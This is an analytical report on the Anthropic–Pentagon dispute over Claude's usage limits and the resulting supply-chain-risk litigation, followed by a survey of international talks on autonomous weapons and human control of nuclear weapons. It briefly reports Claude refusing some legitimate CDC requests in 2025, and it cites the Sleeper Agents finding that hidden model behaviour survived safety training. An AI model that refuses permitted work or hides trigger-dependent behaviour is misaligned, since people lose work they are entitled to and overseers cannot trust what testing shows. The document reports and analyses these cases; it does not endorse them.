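On free speech, Lin relied mostly on what officials had written. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post. Lin concluded that the government had set out to make an example of a critic. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

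The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

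Its September ruling depended on the word "manipulate". A government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, had described the fear that Anthropic would object to a military operation and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is enough to count as manipulating the product's design, so he did not need to find any such plan. In his view, whether the law applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode.

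The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. The two readings are compatible because "an adversary" is much narrower than "any person". The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. He concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term.

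The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but not why the government told unrelated agencies and companies to cut ties. The public quarrel better explains those orders. Katsas was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from defence work, and the contract dispute might have been reason enough for that.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the specific words before it. She argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile or deceptive acts, so "otherwise manipulate" should too. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces, even in good faith, a lawful restriction the government dislikes. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could apply to a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who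 does not pay.

Henderson's reading fits the surrounding words better, and it doesn't treat an ordinary feature of commercial software as a national security risk. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in this law after using "an adversary" in the earlier one. But both phrases describe who can pose a risk, and a law can apply to anyone and still require bad intent.

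### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full court, to reconsider. It argued that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also said the court had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court,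 according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and no decision on the petition had appeared by early December. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Henderson's dissent and the number of companies the ruling could affect give Anthropic a better chance than most petitioners. Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

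For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, while civilian agencies can still use Claude. How far the ban reaches for contractors is unclear. The National Law Review asks whether it covers a personnel or accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract. Some contractors may drop Claude entirely rather than work out what is covered, so Anthropic could lose business that the ban does not legally cover.

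The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models in the war with Iran even after its talks with the company collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In March the department ordered its offices to remove the models within 180 days, or by about 1 September. Ten days after that date, it was still preparing to finish moving its classified work off them by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

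A department may have to keep using a tool it distrusts until it finds a replacement, so the delay does not show that its fears were false. Its interest in new Anthropic products is harder to explain. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the press reported that the NSA had begun using it.

### The best argument on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should control the military without needing a supplier's permission. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Troops defending a base against a drone attack would not have time to make that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policies, but if those policies allow exceptions, someone has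 to grant them.

The government could also point to a case in which Claude refused legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody suggested it had acted maliciously. A refusal during a battle could do more harm before anyone fixed the problem.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but they do not justify telling the housing finance agency to stop using Claude or telling a defence contractor not to sell Anthropic office furniture. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to a competitor.

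Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows more than its customer about how its product fails. An aircraft maker can say that a plane cannot safely carry a certain load without taking control of the air force. Amodei also said the limits concerned broad areas of use, "and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

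This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. If reliability is the problem with weapons, better models and testing could eventually solve it, and Anthropic would have no reason to keep the limit. How much the state may know about its citizens is a political question, and an AI company has no special authority on it. Anthropic can still decline work it finds wrong, as any business can, but it cannot claim to know better than Congress, and it claims only that Congress hasn't dealt with the problem.

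### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. At $100 million a year, that was about 0.7% of the company's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February. If losing the contract had been the only risk, refusing would have cost Anthropic little.

The threatened designation was far more serious. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the contract's maximum value. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

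Anthropic now says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded damages. Anthropic could have lost sales while growing, but its run rate has risen from $14 billion to more than $65 billion, so any losses are hard to see from outside.

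Lin gave little weight to this growth because she had suspended the measures in March. But she could not suspend the second designation, which has applied throughout, so the ban on Claude in defence work has not stopped Anthropic from growing very fast. Most of the danger to the company probably came from the wider boycott, which had hardly taken effect when she blocked it.

Hegseth had already threatened Amodei in person with the designation when Amodei refused on 26 February. Amodei could not have known that a judge would block the boycott, or that Claude would top Apple's US download chart that weekend. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about these two limits. It doesn't provide similar evidence about the many other military uses that the company accepted.

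The Pentagon also gave up a model that its Secretary admired, on the eve of a war, rather than accept two limits on uses it said it did not want. Its leaders evidently cared a great deal about the principle that suppliers do not set limits.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the break. It said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract extract it published let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

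That condition makes the limit much weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon's directive permits some weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI argued that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its directive. But the limit still mostly holds the Pentagon to its own existing rules. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

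OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, keep running its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, whose monitoring software could not intervene or report to the company. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier might interfere with its AI, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. The Pentagon's choice makes more sense if it mainly objected to a supplier claiming the right to forbid lawful uses.

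In a memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was not neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI. He was right that the published wording gave OpenAI little power to refuse a lawful use, but technical safeguards can still prevent accidents.

OpenAI published its national security principles on 8 July. It repeated that its contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unless OpenAI has since renegotiated the February wording, the contract bars less than the flat ban suggested by the principles. OpenAI also wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

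Press reports said xAI accepted all lawful uses for classified work in February, before Anthropic's deadline. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly said its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also denied Google any veto over lawful operations, which leaves the company little way to enforce those limits. Google signed even though hundreds of its employees had urged it to refuse classified work. A similar protest in 2018 had ended the company's part in Maven.

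Defence technology firms mostly took the Pentagon's side. Palmer Luckey, founder of drone maker Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He argued that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that a supplier should not make that decision. He has a point about vague terms, but a contract can define them and leave disputes to a court.

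Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that AI companies would invite nationalisation if they eliminated office jobs and also refused to help the military. Both firms earn much of their money from the Pentagon, so they risked little by supporting it. But Palantir had some reason to want a settlement, because it had built Claude into its military software.

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms but said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, and so did four technology trade associations, including CCIA. The associations' members had a selfish reason to help, since the government could use the same law against any of them.

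### From one supplier to all of them

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, extended part of the Pentagon's position to other agencies that use AI for national security. Hegseth's January strategy governs only the Pentagon's own contracts.

Its ban on disabling or materially changing a military AI system without approval addresses the Pentagon's most reasonable fear, that a system might stop working during an operation. The ban applies to every supplier without declaring any of them a security threat. Hegseth had told Congress in March that no less drastic measure was reasonably available, but a contract clause like this appears to be one, at least for the risk of interference. It would not have addressed models trained to refuse certain tasks, which is why the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" matters so much.

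The rule could also hinder safety work. Suppose OpenAI found that an attacker could trick its model into leaking classified files. It would need the government's approval before adding a filter to block the trick, if the filter materially changed the system. Officials would presumably approve an urgent fix, but might be slower to accept one that made the model refuse more requests.

A supplier can still turn down a contract, but a company with a large government business will find it harder to walk away than Anthropic did.

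### Can a contract stand in for a law?

Anthropic's limits lasted about two years, and the Pentagon was content to use Claude under them for most of that time. Contracts are also quicker to write than statutes, but they have serious weaknesses as a way of controlling the military.

A contract covers only one company's product. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The department could use another model to analyse Americans' data in a way Anthropic forbade, unless every capable developer insisted on the same limit.

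A supplier may never learn that the military has broken the terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and the most sensitive ones are classified. It could only ask how Claude was being used, and asking could make the Pentagon trust it less. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

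Suing would be difficult even if Anthropic found a breach. The government can try to keep classified evidence out of court, or end the contract and buy elsewhere. Americans under surveillance generally could not sue over a contract between the Pentagon and a software company, and might not know the contract existed.

The dispute may be more useful as a prompt for legislation. The Senate committee's defence bill covers both issues Anthropic raised, and if Congress passed those provisions, they would apply regardless of which model the Pentagon used. Congressional committees could also demand records of how the military uses AI, which Anthropic had no power to do.

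## International limits on military AI and the US position

American laws and contracts cannot limit what China or Russia does with autonomous weapons, but a treaty could if both countries joined it and complied. The United States has argued since at least 2017, under presidents of both parties, that existing law is enough, and it points to Directive 3000.09 as an example of how a country can regulate itself. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to work on the question for two more years, without deciding whether the result should be binding.

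### Where governments discuss it

| Forum | How it decides | What it can produce | Would that bind the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Consensus of 128 member states | A protocol that bans or restricts a weapon, or voluntary guidelines | Only a protocol that the US ratified |
| UN General Assembly | Majority vote of up to 193 states | Resolutions, which can also launch treaty talks | Only a treaty that the US ratified |
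| REAIM summits | Each government chooses whether to sign | Statements of principle | No |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Each government chooses whether to endorse it | Shared practices for military AI | No |

The CCW dates from 1980, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Its members set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016. In 2023 they told the group to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Events in Focus (2026). They chose the word "instrument" because it can mean either a treaty or a set of guidelines.

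Any member can block a new protocol, but a protocol binds only the countries that accept it, so the United States could let others adopt one and stay out. It still has reason to object, because a treaty can put pressure on countries that never join. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the US did not ratify the 1997 landmine treaty, yet over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. That pressure can fade, and Hegseth loosened the landmine policy in December 2025.

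In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, the US launched its own Political Declaration. It asked governments to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. The US based it on Pentagon policies (Breaking Defense, 2023), so the Pentagon had to change very little to endorse it.

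### What the US has said, and how it has voted

In a 2017 working paper published by the Department of Defense, the US told the Geneva experts that the law of war "provides a robust and appropriate framework for the regulation of all weapons". It also favoured national legal reviews of new weapons. In 2021 it rejected a binding agreement and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). In 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a treaty.

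The Biden administration opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons but voted for UN General Assembly resolutions that expressed concern about them. The Trump administration has voted against such resolutions. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

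| Year | For | Against | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Against |

The resolutions also became more demanding. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the Geneva group to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 the committee called for negotiations. A Democratic administration might therefore have voted against the later texts too.

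The administration's other votes are harder to explain this way. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The US voted no, although the resolution created no rules. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, American diplomats said they would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They feared the talks would be a first step towards a global regime that controlled American troops.

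They also said that they welcomed discussions outside the UN. Two months later, governments held one such discussion at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain. The Spanish hosts proposed voluntary principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, robust testing and clear chains of command. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed. The US and China did not, although the US had signed the statements from the 2023 and 2024 summits. Neither objections to the UN nor the difficulty of verifying a treaty can explain the US refusal, since the UN did not run the summit and the principles were not a treaty. The administration seems to have become reluctant to accept even voluntary international commitments on military AI.

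The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the 2025 votes to Trump's talk of a race for AI dominance and to technology executives' warnings about international controls. The US position does resemble the executives' views, but this does not show that they changed the policy, because the US was arguing that existing law was enough years before companies such as OpenAI had anything to sell to the Pentagon.

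### The November conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the latest ran from 16 to 20 November 2026. The expert group had already agreed on draft elements. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that the draft aims to preserve "appropriate human judgement". This is very close to the Pentagon's standard, so the two sides disagreed more about whether the rules should be binding than about their content.

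Seven countries, led by Brazil, proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The US wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding one. It gave its reasons in a working paper, which Edwards (2026) describes in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

The members compromised on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The US got neither the longer timetable it wanted nor a guarantee that the result would be voluntary. Treaty supporters did not get the immediate start they wanted, and any member can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

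Russia did most of the obstructing. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying a Guardian report, says diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith, whereas they said the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from condemning its war in Ukraine at the conference. Because Russia was opposed, the US never had to decide whether to block a binding mandate alone.

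Support for a treaty is broad, but the totals depend on what is counted. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, while press reports put the number pushing for one at the conference at about 100. Reports conflict on where France and Germany stand. WGCU lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a voluntary agreement. Both countries said the draft was ready for formal negotiations. The confusion may arise because a government can want negotiations to start without having decided that the result should be binding.

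China's position is even less clear. It abstained in October, but Antena 3 lists it among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one, in November. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", wording she considers deliberately ambiguous. China's past proposals would ban only weapons that nobody can stop once they are running. Few armies want such a weapon, so a treaty with that definition would change very little.

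Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the US could not veto it there, but they would almost certainly not join.

### The case against a treaty

The official American case relies mainly on three claims. According to Edwards, the US argued in its November paper that governments can write and update voluntary rules faster than treaties, that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for members and non-members, and that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. A missile that recognises its target may kill fewer bystanders than one that only flies to a set of coordinates.

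The third claim is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but most supporters of a treaty are not asking for that. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban two kinds, those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It would only restrict the rest, so a gun that defends a ship against missiles could remain legal. The main disagreement is over weapons that target people, which Directive 3000.09 would let the Pentagon approve.

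Strategists also argue that if the US gave up a useful weapon and China secretly kept it, American troops could suffer heavier losses in a war. They worry most about the precedent of the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

The CCW's own rules partly address this problem. A country at war generally does not owe a protocol's duties to an opponent that has not joined it, so the US would not have to fight under limits that its opponent had openly refused. But the rules don't help much against a member that cheats in secret. A country that wants to leave must wait a year, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. A government that discovered the cheating during a war therefore could not withdraw in time to fight without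 the limits.

This gives the Pentagon a better reason than speed to prefer voluntary rules. Voluntary rules are no easier to verify, but the US could drop them as soon as it caught a rival breaking them. Rivals know this too, so they have less reason to rely on American promises.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

An intercontinental missile is big, expensive and hard to hide. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each weapon had its own identification number, and inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. If a country declared 12 missiles at a base and inspectors found 14, the extra two were evidence of a violation.

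Suppose instead that two countries agree that a person must approve each attack on a human target. Inspectors visit a base and find 500 drones, all of which request an operator's permission before firing. There are at least four problems.

1. The same drone with different software could fire without asking, and it would look exactly the same.
2. The country could install the other software in an afternoon, after the inspectors left.
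3. Reading the code might reveal how the drone finds targets and how to fool it, so neither side would want to show it to the other.
4. Tests might miss a mode that the country had hidden on purpose, much as safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

Violations are also hard to spot after an attack, because a crater looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how involved humans were in a particular attack.

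One partial solution, proposed in 2013 by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, is for each weapon to keep a sealed record of what its operator saw and ordered. The country would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code computed from it, which would no longer match if anyone changed the record. If investigators later questioned a strike, the country could produce the record for them to check against the code. This would protect military secrets until someone had a reason to ask for them. It wouldn't cover a drone that the country never declared, and it can't show whether an operator who approved 20 strikes in a minute really thought about any of them.

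Governments can more easily check rules about things they can see. For example, they could ban explosives on drones in a border area or limit the number of drones that fly together. But such rules would leave out much of what worries the Red Cross.

### The case for limits anyway

Several weapons treaties work without much verification. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which the US ratified in 2009, provides for no inspections, yet no army is known to have used such lasers in battle on any scale. The ban is an imperfect precedent for autonomous weapons, since armies had less use for blinding lasers than they have for drones that can't be jammed. But it does show that governments can agree to ban a weapon before it becomes common, which is why campaigners want limits on autonomous weapons soon.

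The landmine treaty changed the behaviour of many countries, including some that never joined. But a ban is most likely to fail when a country thinks it needs the weapon to survive. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

The most common reason for wanting limits is the danger to civilians, but the law of war also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told WGCU that autonomous weapons may not recognize the signals that distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting. The US could answer that the law already forbids attacking them, but existing law mostly requires someone to judge each weapon and each attack separately. A treaty could ban a type of weapon before an attack.

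The main US alternative to international limits is national weapons reviews. Human Rights Watch pointed out in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that these reviews are already a legal duty for many countries under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The US never ratified that addition but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. But each country reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the results, so a rival learns little from being told that a weapon passed.

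Proliferation gives the great powers a selfish reason to accept limits. The software is cheap to copy, and WGCU describes the fear that someone could program a swarm to kill everyone carrying a poster. Rich countries have the most to lose if any militia can buy such a swarm. The great powers also share an interest in avoiding accidental war. If American and Chinese drones near Taiwan each had permission to return fire automatically, one mistaken shot could start a battle before either government knew. In a security dilemma like this one, a limit could make both sides safer if each could trust the other to keep it. That trust would require some way of checking compliance, or a rule that both sides would want to keep anyway.

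### Human control of nuclear weapons

The most important agreement so far is on a rule of that second kind. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments used nearly the same words in their accounts of the meeting, and the UN General Assembly later quoted the phrase in a resolution.

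In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department urged China and Russia to declare that only humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons, as the US, Britain and France had already done, according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China agreed six months later in a joint statement with the US, but Russia has not made a similar joint statement with the US.

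The two countries gave up little, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war. The statement is also narrower than the earlier American promise. In 2022 the US, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The 2024 statement covers only the decision. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would be relying on a false report.

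The Arms Control Association adds that nobody has agreed on definitions and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The US, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained. The Assembly also called on countries to publish their policies on this. ORF, an Indian think tank, thinks the nuclear powers were trying to avoid future limits on their strategy. This is plausible for the US, Britain and France, because they had promised human control themselves three years earlier.

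### The AI dialogue with China

The Trump administration has been more willing to discuss AI directly with China than at the UN. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and a Chinese state report called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries would also set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents.

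The two governments described the agreement differently. The US said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". China said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the most about the talks on the American side. In November he said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met in the week of the Geneva conference. American diplomats in Geneva said the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. It is unclear what, if anything, they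 agreed.

The incident channel may depend on laws that the US doesn't have. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on which incidents justified a warning. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, Washington couldn't warn Beijing unless the company noticed the attack and told the government.

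The channel also would not set any limits. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. A warning could still prevent a war if it convinced China that an attack was an accident.

### What American companies want from other countries

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for international cooperation mostly on how fast companies develop AI, and much less on weapons. Both support coordinating the pace of development, and Amodei extended the idea to agreements with China in his September essay. None of this would stop a military from using existing models.

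A limit on training would be easier to check than a limit on autonomous weapons. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in many of the American laws, would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second. A country could hide a small data centre, but it would struggle to hide the power supply and cooling of the largest ones, and few companies can make the chips. By contrast, a drone's targeting software can run on one small chip. However, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, which makes a training limit less effective.

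Companies use China to argue for different policies. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition as a reason for the federal government to shield developers from state laws. Anthropic supports tight controls on chip exports, which would slow China down. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that cutting China off encourages it to build its own. Each company's position serves its own interests, though the position may still be right.

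The claim that China will not slow down is a good argument against a limit that binds only Americans, but a poor one against offering China a limit that binds both countries, since the only way to find out whether China would accept is to ask. Amodei has the harder task of explaining why China would agree to slow down while it is behind. A pause would preserve the American lead, and Chinese leaders have little reason to accept that unless they fear the technology more than they fear losing.
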